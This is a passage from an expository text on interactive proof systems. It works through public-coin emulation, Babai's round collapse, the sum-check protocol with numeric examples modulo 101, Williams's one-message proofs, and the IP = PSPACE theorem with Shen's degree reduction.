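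The prover must convince V that S has the larger size. It can easily prove that a pair belongs to S by sending the renumbering that produced H. But V can't estimate the size of S by picking strings at random and seeing how often the prover can prove that they belong to S, because S fills far too little of the space of all strings. There are 2^{n(n−1)/2} graphs on n numbered vertices, vastly more than n!.

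Hashing solves this problem. V picks a random function h that maps long strings to strings of k bits, where 2ᵏ is between two and four times the larger size. V also picks a random k-bit target t and sends h and t to the prover, who must find an element of S that h maps to t. The function h must send any two different strings to independent, uniformly random values. The functions h(x) = ax + b over a suitable finite field, with outputs truncated to k bits, have this property and are easy to compute.

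The larger S is, the more likely it is that one of its elements lands on the target t. In the example, k = 12, so there are 4,096 possible targets. If the graphs are isomorphic, S has 720 elements, and the chance that one of them lands on t is at most 720/4,096, or about 18%. If they are not, S has 1,440 elements. Their chance would be 1,440/4,096, except that several of them may land on t together. Arora and Barak's calculation allows for this by subtracting half the square of 1,440/4,096, which leaves at least 28%. V repeats the test and accepts if the prover succeeds more than 23% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,400 repetitions bring the error below one in a million, whereas the private-coin protocol needed twenty rounds. V's coins no longer need to be secret, because the two graphs fix the size of S before V tosses any coins, and seeing h and t can't help a prover find an element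 of S that lands on t when there is none.

For an arbitrary private-coin protocol, the relevant set consists of the coin sequences that lead V to accept (Sudan and Glasser, 2007, *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*). This set is large if the claim is true and small if it is false. The prover uses one size test to show that V could have asked many questions that each arise from many accepting coin sequences. It then uses a second test to show that one particular question arises from many such sequences. Converting the protocol to public coins this way adds only two messages, but it can increase the honest prover's work by more than any polynomial factor, according to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021).

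### Few rounds are not enough for UNSAT

The limits of interactive proofs are easier to prove when the coins are public. AM is the class of problems with a two-message public-coin proof, in which Arthur sends random bits, Merlin replies once, and Arthur runs a deterministic check. Babai showed that allowing any larger fixed number of messages doesn't enlarge the class.

The key step is to change the order of moves. Suppose Merlin first sends a message y of s bits, Arthur then tosses coins, and Merlin replies. In the new version, Arthur first sends m independent sets of coin tosses, and Merlin must choose a single y for all of them and win the majority of the m games. When the claim is true, this requirement doesn't hurt Merlin's chances. When it is false, any fixed y wins the majority with probability at most e^{−m/18}, by the same bound as before. Merlin now sees the coins before choosing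 y, but has only 2ˢ messages to choose from. With m = 20s, the probability that any of them wins is still exponentially small. Merlin can send y and all the replies together, so two messages are enough. Babai and Moran (1988) refined the method so that it halves the number of messages even when that number grows with the input.

This result limits what constant-round proofs can do for UNSAT. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by the statements that can express a "yes" answer. Each level allows a fixed number of alternating blocks of ∃ and ∀ over strings of polynomial length, followed by a condition that can be checked in polynomial time. NP has a single ∃ block and coNP a single ∀ block. Most complexity theorists believe that each extra block makes new problems expressible. If extra blocks add nothing beyond some level, the hierarchy collapses to that level. In 1987 Ravi Boppana,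 Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved that if every problem in coNP has a constant-round interactive proof, the hierarchy collapses to its second level, where statements have two blocks.

Babai and Moran derive this from the change in the order of moves. In any statement of the form "there exists y such that for all z, the check passes", fixing y leaves a coNP claim, which by assumption has a two-message proof. Merlin can therefore prove the whole statement in three messages, by sending y and then carrying out that proof, and Babai's theorem reduces the three messages to two. One can also arrange that an honest Merlin always succeeds. The original statement is then true exactly when every random string from Arthur has a convincing reply, which turns the ∃∀ statement into a ∀∃ statement. Negating both sides gives the reverse swap. A three-block statement ∃∀∃ therefore turns into ∃∃∀, which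 is ∃∀, and longer statements shrink in the same way.

If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, UNSAT has no interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds. Nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

The twenty-graph protocol shows that graph non-isomorphism is almost certainly easier than UNSAT. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, non-isomorphism would be coNP-complete, and the protocol would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. Babai gave more direct evidence in 2015, when he announced an algorithm that takes 2^{(log n)^c} steps, for some constant c, to decide whether two graphs with n vertices are isomorphic. This running time, called quasipolynomial, is far below what the algorithms known in October 2026 need for 3-SAT. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, Babai's algorithm would also solve SAT in quasipolynomial time,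 which would refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

The graph protocol is also weak evidence that interaction achieves more than certificates. A two-message public-coin proof is close to a written one. Babai and Moran remark that if humanity could agree on a certified random string, say from a Geiger counter, the prover's reply to it might be worth recording for posterity. Goldreich and colleagues showed that non-isomorphism has short certificates if the prover and verifier can consult the same endless table of random bits. Non-isomorphism may also have short certificates without such a table.

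An interactive proof that goes clearly beyond NP would have to handle UNSAT, with a number of rounds that grows with the formula. In the late 1980s there was little reason to expect one. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle in 1987, a black box that every party may query, relative to which some coNP problem has no interactive proof with any number of rounds. Any protocol for UNSAT would therefore have to use a property of formulas that no longer holds once such an oracle is added. The sum-check protocol, which followed in December 1989, uses such a property by turning the formula into a polynomial, and it takes one round for each variable.

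## The sum-check protocol: proving that a formula has no solution

In the late 1980s, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could do little more than NP and that no coNP-complete problem had an interactive proof, as Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). They disproved this with what is now called the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince V of exactly how many satisfying assignments a formula has, including that it has none.

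### Counting solutions

#SAT ("sharp SAT") is the problem of computing how many assignments satisfy a formula. The formula F = (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z) has three: one with y false and both x and z true, and two with y true, z false and x either way. SAT asks whether the count is above 0, and UNSAT asks whether it is 0.

#P is the class of all counting problems of this kind. A function f is in #P if there are a fixed k and a polynomial-time check R such that, for every input w,

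f(w) = the number of strings y of length at most |w|ᵏ that pass the check R(w, y).

An NP problem is to decide whether a certificate exists, and the matching #P problem is to count the certificates. #SAT is complete for #P because the translation from certificates to formulas can make each certificate correspond to exactly one satisfying assignment. An interactive proof settles yes-or-no questions, so the claim to be proved here is that a formula has exactly T satisfying assignments.

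An obvious protocol splits the count by one variable at a time, but it almost never catches a false claim. The prover states how many satisfying assignments have the first variable, x, false and how many have it true, and V checks that the two numbers add up to T. V then picks one half at random and asks the prover to split it by the second variable, and so on until a single assignment is left, which V tests. If the formula has one satisfying assignment and the prover claims that it has none, V has to choose the right half n times in a row to catch the error, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Following both halves every time would require V to test all 2ⁿ assignments.

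The sum-check protocol merges the two halves into a single claim instead of choosing between them. If the prover lies about either half, the merged claim is almost certainly false. Merging them requires defining the formula's value at points other than "true" and "false".

### Turning the formula into a polynomial

Arithmetisation replaces a formula with a polynomial that agrees with it when 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It works from the inside of the formula outwards, with one rule for each connective.

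| formula | polynomial |
|---|---|
| ¬a | 1 − a |
| a ∧ b | ab |
| a ∨ b | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) |

The third rule follows from the other two, since "a or b" means "not both not-a and not-b".

Take the formula x ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ ¬y. It has no satisfying assignment, because the first and last parts force x to be true and y to be false, and then the middle part fails. The middle part turns into 1 − (1 − (1 − x))(1 − y), which is 1 − x(1 − y). The whole formula becomes

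g(x, y) = x · (1 − x(1 − y)) · (1 − y).

The polynomial g is 0 at all four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1, because its first factor is 0 when x = 0, its last is 0 when y = 1, and its middle one is 0 at x = 1, y = 0. At other inputs g can be nonzero. For example, g(2, 0) = −2.

On inputs of 0s and 1s, the polynomial equals 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Its sum over all 2ⁿ such inputs is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, so the formula has no solution exactly when the sum is 0.

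The degree of g in each variable is at most the number of times that variable occurs in the formula. In the example, x and y each occur twice, and g has degree 2 in each. V should keep g in factored form, since multiplying it out can produce exponentially many terms. Evaluating the factored form at a point takes only a few operations per connective.

V and the prover do all their arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The p possible remainders form a finite field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0. The prime must be larger than the largest possible number of satisfying assignments. For example, the formula x ∨ y has three satisfying assignments, so modulo 3 a prover could truthfully show that the sum is 0 although the formula is satisfiable. A formula with n variables has at most 2ⁿ satisfying assignments,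 so any prime above 2ⁿ is safe. There is always one below 2ⁿ⁺¹, and the prover can send it to V with a short certificate that it is prime. Remainders modulo this prime have at most n + 1 bits, so the arithmetic is fast.

### The protocol, step by step

Let g have the variables x₁, …, xₙ, with degree at most dᵢ in xᵢ. The prover claims that g sums to T over all 0/1 inputs. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, sets out the rounds in essentially this way:

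1. The prover sends the coefficients of a polynomial q₁(X) in one variable. An honest prover leaves the first variable of g open as X and sums over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
2. V checks that q₁ has degree at most d₁ and that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = T.
3. V picks a random number r₁ from 0 to p − 1 and sends it to the prover. The new claim is that g, with its first variable fixed at r₁, sums to q₁(r₁) over the 0/1 values of the other variables.
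4. They treat the second variable in the same way, with q₁(r₁) in place of T, and then each later one.
5. After the last variable, V computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) from the formula and accepts if it equals qₙ(rₙ).

After each round, the remaining claim has the same form as the original but one fewer variable, so Vasudevan (2021) writes the protocol as a recursive procedure in *The Power of Interactive Proofs*.

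Here is a run on the example, modulo 101, with an honest prover who claims that the sum is 0.

In the first round, the prover adds g(X, 0) = X(1 − X) and g(X, 1) = 0 and sends

q₁(X) = X − X².

V checks that the degree is at most 2 and that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 0 + 0 = 0, as claimed. It then sends the challenge 5. The running value is q₁(5) = 5 − 25 = −20 ≡ 81 (mod 101).

In the second round, the prover sends g(5, Y), which is

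q₂(Y) = 5(1 − 5(1 − Y))(1 − Y) = −20 + 45Y − 25Y².

V checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = −20 + 0 = −20, which is again 81 modulo 101. Its second challenge is 7, and q₂(7) = −20 + 315 − 1,225 = −930, which is 80 modulo 101.

No variables remain, so V itself evaluates the formula's polynomial at (5, 7) and gets g(5, 7) = 5 · 31 · (−6) = −930, or 80. The two values agree, so V accepts. An honest prover passes every check whatever the challenges are, so completeness holds with probability 1.

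### What happens to a lie

Suppose a cheating prover claims that the formula has one satisfying assignment, so the sum should be 1. It can't send the true polynomial X − X², because its values at 0 and 1 add to 0 and V would reject at once. It could send X² instead, which passes the first check because 0 + 1 = 1.

The lie succeeds only if V picks a challenge X for which X² and X − X² are equal. That requires 2X² − X = X(2X − 1) = 0, so either X = 0 or 2X = 1. Modulo 101, the second equation gives X = 51, since 2 · 51 = 102. At these two challenges the running value is correct, and the prover can answer honestly for the rest of the protocol. At the other 99 the running value is wrong, and the prover has to keep lying. For example, if V sends 5, the running value is 25, but the true value is 81.

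The prover then needs a second polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 25. One good choice is −62 + 80Y − 32Y². Its values at 0 and 1 are −62 and −14, which add up to −76, or 25 modulo 101, so it passes the check. It differs from the honest q₂ by −7(Y − 2)(Y − 3), so the two are equal only at Y = 2 and Y = 3. If V sends 7, the prover's polynomial gives 41, but V computes g(5, 7) = 80 and rejects.

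The prover thus has two lucky challenges out of 101 in the first round and, if it misses those, another two out of 101 in the second. Its overall chance of success is 400/10,201, or about 3.9%, and no other strategy does better.

V must check the degree of the prover's polynomial. Otherwise, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals X − X² everywhere except at X = 1, where it equals 1. This polynomial would pass 100 of the 101 possible challenges. V must also wait for the prover's message before tossing its coins, although it need not hide them. If the prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 23 + 57X − X². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101, as the false claim requires. Its value at 5 is 81, which is correct, so V would accept.

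### The soundness proof

The general proof relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d over a field has at most d roots. This holds because each root r gives a factor X − r, and dividing by that factor lowers the degree by one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, since their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d.

The theorem states that if the claimed sum is false, then, whatever the prover does, V accepts with probability at most

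(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / p.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables. With no variables, g is a number. V computes it and never accepts a false value, so the error is 0.

Suppose that the theorem holds for n − 1 variables, and let the prover make a false claim about a polynomial with n variables. If the prover sends the true q₁, the values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, so V rejects. The prover must therefore send a different polynomial of degree at most d₁, which agrees with q₁ at no more than d₁ of the p possible challenges. V picks one of these with probability at most d₁/p, and the remaining claim is then true. Otherwise the remaining claim is false and involves n − 1 variables, so by assumption V accepts it with probability at most (d₂ + … + dₙ)/p. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

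In the example, the bound is (2 + 2)/101, or just under 4%. Each dᵢ is at most the number of times xᵢ occurs in the formula, so the degrees sum to at most the total number of variable occurrences. With a prime above 2ⁿ, the error is at most that total divided by 2ⁿ, so the protocol does not need to be repeated.

### What it costs, and what it proves

The protocol takes n rounds. In round i the prover sends dᵢ + 1 coefficients of n + 1 bits each, and V sends back one number of the same size. V does a number of additions and multiplications proportional to the sum of the degrees, then evaluates g once. As Kalai (2025) notes in *The Power of Interactive Proof Systems*, V's messages are only random numbers, so this is a public-coin protocol.

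In a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses of three variables each, the variables occur 1,290 times, so the prover sends at most 1,390 coefficients of 101 bits, or about 18 kilobytes. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 1,290/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. The honest prover does far more work, since the original protocol essentially requires it to compute the whole truth table, as *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* points out.

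Running the protocol with T = 0 therefore gives an interactive proof for UNSAT. Because UNSAT is coNP-complete, V can first translate any coNP claim into a formula, so every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. Seinosuke Toda showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it can obtain answers to #P problems. V can run Toda's algorithm and have the prover prove each answer, so every problem in the hierarchy also has an interactive proof.

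The number of rounds in the sum-check protocol grows with the formula, so the protocol does not contradict the theorem that constant-round proofs for UNSAT would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. Lund and colleagues note that the number of rounds can be cut by any constant factor. They believed theirs was the first interactive proof that appears to need an unbounded number of rounds.

Their own protocol proves the value of a permanent. To compute the permanent of an N × N matrix, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all N! ways of choosing. Leslie Valiant had shown that this is #P-complete even when all entries are 0 or 1. The protocol expands a permanent into permanents of smaller matrices and then merges the claims about them in pairs. To merge the claims that C has permanent c and D has permanent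 d, the prover sends the polynomial

f(X) = per(C + X(D − C)).

V checks that f(0) = c and f(1) = d, then continues with the single matrix given by a random value of X. The version for formulas, which Lund and colleagues credit to Babai and Fortnow and to Adi Shamir, merges two claims in the same way.

The result also fails relative to an oracle that Fortnow and Sipser had built, under which some coNP problem has no interactive proof. With such an oracle, the protocol for formulas fails at its last step, where V computes g(5, 7) by replacing each of the formula's connectives with its polynomial. An arbitrary oracle is defined only on queries made of 0s and 1s, and nothing determines a low-degree value for it at 5 and 7. Lund and colleagues knew of no earlier result that contradicted a published oracle result in this way.

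### What the polynomials contribute

A formula with no satisfying assignment and a formula with exactly one have truth tables that differ in a single row out of 2ⁿ, and V has little hope of finding that row. Meir's *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes* starts from this difficulty. An error-correcting code turns messages into longer strings, called codewords, so that any two different messages yield codewords that differ in many places. If V could read any place it chose in a suitable encoding of the truth table, it would check whether a random place is 0 and would need no prover.

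Low-degree polynomials are such a code, since the lists of values of two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places out of p. The natural encoding of a truth table is the unique polynomial that agrees with it on 0/1 inputs and has degree at most 1 in each variable. For an unsatisfiable formula, this is the zero polynomial. But V can't, in general, compute the values of this encoding. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* shows why. Setting every variable to ½ (meaning 51 when p = 101) and multiplying the result by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. For x ∨ y, the polynomial is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), its value at (½, ½) is ¾, and four times that is 3. Computing this one value is therefore as hard as #SAT.

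V can compute g instead, but g is a different polynomial with the same values on 0/1 inputs. The formula in the example is unsatisfiable, but g(5, 7) is 80. Meir's example is the unsatisfiable formula x ∧ ¬x, which becomes the nonzero polynomial x(1 − x). A nonzero value of g at a random point therefore doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about the encoding, which V can't evaluate, to a claim about g.

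Meir proved that the sum-check protocol works with general error-correcting codes, not only polynomials. In place of a polynomial in n variables, he uses an n-dimensional grid of field elements in which every line parallel to an axis is a codeword of some fixed linear code. Adding codewords of a linear code gives another codeword, so leaving the first coordinate open and summing over the others also gives a codeword. The prover sends this codeword in place of q₁. V checks that it is a codeword and that the right entries add up to the claimed value, then continues at a random position. If different codewords differ in at least a fraction δ of their positions, each round turns a false claim into a true one with probability at most 1 − δ, so V accepts a false claim after n rounds with probability at most n(1 − δ). For polynomials of degree d, 1 − δ is d/p, which gives the earlier bound.

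Multiplication was harder to replace. The product of two low-degree polynomials has low degree too, so arithmetisation can apply the rule for "and" again and again. Meir's codes allow only one multiplication. He therefore rewrites the formula so that one is enough, by giving every occurrence of a variable its own name and then requiring the copies to be equal. The example would become

x₁ ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ y₁) ∧ ¬y₂, together with x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂.

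Each of these two parts is simple enough for V to compute any place of its encoding directly, and one multiplication joins them.

Meir's proof separates two purposes that polynomials serve at once. Soundness depends only on the distance between codewords and on sums of codewords being codewords. Multiplication lets V compute the last value itself; otherwise the protocol would end in a claim that V can't check. Polynomials serve both purposes with less effort, which is a good reason to keep using them.

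### A proof in one message

V must withhold each challenge until it has the prover's polynomial. If there is only one polynomial, the prover can write it down and V can toss its coins later. Complexity theorists call this a Merlin–Arthur proof, because Merlin speaks first and Arthur then tosses coins and decides. Lund and colleagues describe such proofs as publishable, meaning that anyone can check them years later without the prover's help.

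The first message of the sum-check protocol won't do as it stands, because it leaves V with a sum over 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, balances the work by letting the message deal with half of the variables at once. There are 2^{n/2} ways to set the first half of the variables. Number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each variable xⱼ in that half, let ψⱼ be the polynomial of degree below 2^{n/2} for which ψⱼ(i) is the value of xⱼ in setting number i. Then define

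R(t) = the sum of g(ψ₁(t), …, ψ_{n/2}(t), b) over all 0/1 settings b of the second half.

For each i, R(i) is the number of satisfying assignments that begin with setting number i. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The prover sends the coefficients of a polynomial Q, which should be R.
2. V picks a random number r and computes R(r) itself, by adding up 2^{n/2} values of g. It rejects if Q(r) is different.
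3. V evaluates Q at 0, 1, 2, …, 2^{n/2} − 1 and adds up the results, which gives the number of satisfying assignments.

With two variables, ψ₁(t) is t, and the proof for the example is t − t². If V picks r = 5, it computes g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −20 + 0, which is 81 modulo 101, and compares this with Q(5).

If g has total degree d, then R has degree at most d · 2^{n/2}. A false Q passes with probability at most d · 2^{n/2}/p, which is below d/2^{n/2} for a prime above 2ⁿ. With a fast method for evaluating a polynomial at many points in the third step, the proof length and the checking time are both 2^{n/2} times a polynomial in the size of the formula. For the formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the proof could be 18 exabytes long, a million billion times the 18 kilobytes of the conversation.

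A shorter proof takes longer to check. If its length is about 2^ℓ, V needs time of about 2^{n−ℓ}. With c rounds instead of one, Williams reduces both the length and the checking time to about 2^{n/(c+1)}. For 100 variables, nine rounds would reduce the exponential factor from 2⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰. The sum-check protocol is the extreme case, with one round for every variable.

The saving depends on the coins. Without them, V could compare Q and R at more points than distinct polynomials of their degree can agree on, but that would take about 2^{n/2} comparisons of about 2^{n/2} steps each, or 2ⁿ steps in total. Williams was responding to conjectures by Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo and others. They had proposed that no deterministic checker can use a written proof to refute formulas of every fixed clause width much faster than 2ⁿ, and that coins and a constant number of rounds don't help. Williams's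 construction refuted the second conjecture but not the first.

The counting algorithms of October 2026 also refute the first one. For any fixed clause width they take 2^{o(n)} steps without a prover, so they eventually overtake Williams's proofs for such formulas, though only for absurdly large formulas, as Majdoddin's estimates show. Older randomised algorithms already decided 3-SAT in about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is less than 2^{n/2} ≈ 1.41ⁿ, so Williams's proofs were never the quickest way to become convinced that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable. But they also certify exact counts, and they do so for any Boolean formula.

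For formulas with clauses of unlimited width, the October algorithms change less. Converting such a formula into one with three variables per clause adds new variables in proportion to its length L. Brunner and colleagues report a combined running time of 2^{O(L/√log L)}, which beats 2^{n/2} only if L isn't much larger than the number of variables n. It is still open whether any algorithm solves SAT for these formulas in 2^{(1−ε)n} steps, up to a polynomial factor in the number of clauses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) still gives 2^{n/2} as the checking time for one-message proofs in this case. Williams had asked whether UNSAT, which needs less than an exact count, might have one-message proofs that V can check in about 2^{n/3} steps.

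Nobody expects the length to come down to a polynomial. A one-message proof is a special case of a constant-round proof, so polynomial length for UNSAT would again make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The one known route to shorter proofs goes back to Lund and colleagues. If a small circuit could compute the permanent, the prover could send that circuit, and V could then run the interactive protocol alone, using the circuit to compute the prover's answers. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version for formulas with three variables per clause and a number of clauses proportional to n. If arithmetic circuits of size s(N) compute the N × N permanent, these formulas have one-message proofs of unsatisfiability that take time s(O(n)), up to a polynomial factor. The same message would serve for all formulas of a given length.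 This route would give proofs of polynomial length only if s were a polynomial, which would mean that VP = VNP.

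## From counting to games: every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof

The sum-check protocol proves how many assignments satisfy a formula, but that number doesn't determine whether player E can beat player A, which is the question in TQBF. E wins ∃x ∀y ∃z F but loses ∃x ∃z ∀y F, even though F has the same three satisfying assignments in both games. A protocol for games therefore has to handle the quantifiers one at a time and in order.

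### Quantifiers as arithmetic

"For all y" is an "and" of two cases, y = 0 and y = 1, and "there exists y" is an "or" of the same two cases. The rules of arithmetisation therefore extend to quantifiers. If P(0) and P(1) are the polynomial P with y set to 0 and to 1, then

∀y P becomes P(0) · P(1),

∃y P becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)).

Applying these rules from the innermost quantifier outwards leaves a single number, which is 1 if E wins and 0 if A wins.

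Take the game ∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y). The formula is true when x and y differ, so E wins by setting y to the opposite of x. Its polynomial is

g(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy).

Setting y to 0 leaves x, and setting it to 1 leaves 1 − x. The rule for ∃y gives 1 − (1 − x)x = 1 − x + x². This equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the rule for ∀x gives 1 · 1 = 1.

### Degrees that double

In this example the two cases of y have degree 1 in x, but their product has degree 2. Each further quantifier doubles the degree. Suppose the formula is true exactly when an odd number of x, y and z are true. With y and z set to 0 or 1, its polynomial is either x or 1 − x. The rule for ∀z multiplies these two and gives x(1 − x), whichever value y has. The rule for ∃y then gives 1 − (1 − x + x²)², which has degree 4. If x is the first of 100 variables in a game of this kind, the degree reaches 2⁹⁹.

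The prover would have to send that polynomial in the first round, and it could have about 6 × 10²⁹ coefficients. This problem doesn't arise in counting, because adding polynomials doesn't raise their degree.

### December 1989

The growing degrees were the last obstacle in a race that took one month. Before it began, according to O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem*, Babai had conjectured that an unlimited number of rounds is no more powerful than two messages. On November 27, Noam Nisan e-mailed colleagues a proof that the permanent has an interactive proof with several provers who can't communicate. Babai recalls in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that this was a strong hint, because the oracle that seemed to rule out interactive proofs for coNP also ruled out proofs with several provers, and Nisan's method had already got past it. Fortnow kept asking whether one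 prover was enough. The Chicago group had its protocol on December 11 and e-mailed it to about three dozen people two days later.

Babai guesses that at least a dozen people then tried to prove that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof, knowing that the first announcement would end the race. He and Fortnow had new algebraic methods but could not control the degrees of the polynomials. On December 26 Adi Shamir announced from Israel that he had a proof.

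Shamir rewrote the formula before arithmetising it. After each "for all" he introduced fresh copies of all the earlier variables and required each copy to equal its original, so that no variable passes through more than two "for all"s. For "there exists" he used a plain sum, P(0) + P(1). The final number is positive when E wins, but it can be as large as about 2^{2ⁿ}, so the prover must begin by naming a prime that doesn't divide it. With the "or" rule the number is 0 or 1, so any prime will do. Shamir's full proof appeared in 1992 as *IP = PSPACE*, alongside a simplification by Alexander Shen that lecturers now often teach.

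### Reducing the degree

Shen's repair uses the fact that a quantifier looks at a polynomial only at 0 and 1, where x², x³ and all higher powers equal x. One can therefore replace every power of x with x itself without changing who wins. The reduction operator Rₓ does this:

Rₓ P = (1 − x) · P(0) + x · P(1),

where P(0) and P(1) are now the values of P at x = 0 and x = 1. It turns 1 − x + x² into 1 − x + x, which is 1.

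In the version that Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, sets out, each quantifier is followed by one reduction for every variable introduced so far. The example becomes

∀x Rₓ ∃y Rₓ R_y g.

The computation runs from right to left. Every polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable before a quantifier acts on it, and at most 2 afterwards. Only g can have a higher degree, and its degree in each variable is at most the number of times that variable occurs in the formula.

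Rₓ can change a polynomial's values at points other than 0 and 1. At x = 5, for example, the polynomial 1 − x + x² is 21, but its reduced form is 1. Because V will set the variables to random numbers, the prover must justify each reduction in a separate round.

V removes the operators from left to right. At every stage it holds a claim that the remaining operators, applied to g with some variables set to particular numbers, give the value v. At the start, v is 1. There are two kinds of round:

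- For a quantifier, the prover sends a polynomial P of degree at most 1 in the new variable. V checks that P(0) · P(1) = v for "for all", or that 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)) = v for "there exists". It then sets the variable to a random number r, and P(r) replaces v.
- For a reduction Rₓ, where x currently has the value r, the prover sends the polynomial Q in x as it was before the reduction. V checks that (1 − r) · Q(0) + r · Q(1) = v. It then gives x a new random value r′, and Q(r′) replaces v.

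Here is a run on the example modulo 101, where a negative number stands for its remainder (−37 is 64).

| operator | polynomial sent | V's check | new value | new v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x | 1 | 1 · 1 = 1 | x = 5 | 1 |
| Rₓ | 1 − X + X² | −4 · 1 + 5 · 1 = 1 | x = 8 | 57 |
| ∃y | 8 − 15Y | 1 − (1 − 8)(1 + 7) = 57 | y = 3 | −37 |
| Rₓ | 3 − 5X | −7 · 3 + 8 · (−2) = −37 | x = 2 | −7 |
| R_y | 2 − 5Y + 2Y² | −2 · 2 + 3 · (−1) = −7 | y = 6 | 44 |

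No operators remain, so V computes g(2, 6) = (2 + 6 − 12)(1 − 12) = 44 and accepts.

V must choose a new value of x in a reduction round. Suppose a cheating prover starts the second round with the false claim that v is 2. It can send 6X² − X − 23, which passes the check, since −4 · (−23) + 5 · (−18) = 2. At X = 5 this polynomial has the correct value, 21. If V kept x = 5, the false claim would be followed by a true one, and the prover could be honest from then on. With a fresh random value, the next claim is true only if V picks 5 or 96.

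### Rounds and error

With n variables, the first quantifier has one reduction after it, the second has two, and so on. The number of rounds is therefore

n + n(n + 1)/2 = n(n + 3)/2.

Soundness follows as in the sum-check protocol, by adding up the chances that a random number turns a false claim into a true one. Katz does this for a formula with m clauses of three variables each. Each quantifier contributes 1/p and each reduction 2/p, except that the n reductions next to g contribute up to 3m/p each. The probability that V accepts a false claim is at most

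(3mn + n²)/p.

For a game with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds. With a 64-bit prime, the error is at most about 10⁻¹⁴ and the prover sends about 130 kilobytes, whereas a table of E's replies in a game of that length took 280 terabytes. The prime can be much smaller than the one for counting, which had to exceed 2ⁿ. *IP, PH, and PSPACE* (Beame and Lowd, 2004) uses a field with between n³m and 2n³m elements and still keeps the error below 1/n.

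In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) built a working program based on this method. It places reductions after every "and" and "or", as well as after quantifiers, and also counts solutions. On standard benchmark formulas, the error was at most 10⁻¹⁰ and V's running time was negligible. The honest prover may still need exponential time.

Since TQBF is PSPACE-complete, V can translate any PSPACE problem into such a game first. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has an interactive proof.

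### Why interactive proofs go no further

The converse was already known in the 1980s. For any interactive proof and any input, a machine with polynomial memory can compute the highest probability with which any prover could make V accept. That probability is at least 2/3 if the answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no, so the machine can tell which answer is correct.

The possible conversations form a tree, with a branch for every message that V or the prover might send next. HSE's *Interactive proof systems*, lecture notes from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, assign a number to each point of the tree, starting from the ends:

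1. At the end of a conversation, count the sequences of coin tosses that would have led V to send exactly these messages and then accept.
2. Where V speaks next, add up the numbers of the branches.
3. Where the prover speaks next, take the largest number among the branches.

The best prover's success probability is the number at the root divided by the total number of coin sequences. This count keeps V's coins hidden from the prover, because the prover's choice depends only on the messages so far.

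In the graph protocol with six vertices, V's coins have 2 · 720 = 1,440 equally likely outcomes. If both graphs are hexagons, V might send any of 60 graphs, and whichever original the prover names, V accepts in 12 of the outcomes that produce the graph it sent. V therefore accepts in 60 · 12 = 720 outcomes, so the best prover succeeds with probability 1/2. If the second graph is instead two triangles, every graph that V might send comes from only one of the originals. If the prover always names that original, V accepts in all 1,440 outcomes, so the best prover succeeds with probability 1.

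The tree is exponentially large, but the machine can explore it one branch at a time. It stores only the current conversation and a running number for each message in it. A conversation has polynomially many messages, and each number has polynomially many digits.

Together, the two directions prove that IP = PSPACE without relying on any unproved conjecture. That interaction achieves more than certificates is still only a belief, since nobody has proved that NP differs from PSPACE. The theorem also implies that whenever a prover can establish the yes-answers to a problem, a prover can establish the no-answers too, because PSPACE treats "yes" and "no" alike, even though the definition of IP doesn't. The HSE notes remark that no short direct proof of this seems to be known. In the game protocol, the verifier uses only public coins and always accepts an honest prover, which gives a new proof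 that neither restriction makes IP smaller.

### Conviction without a certificate

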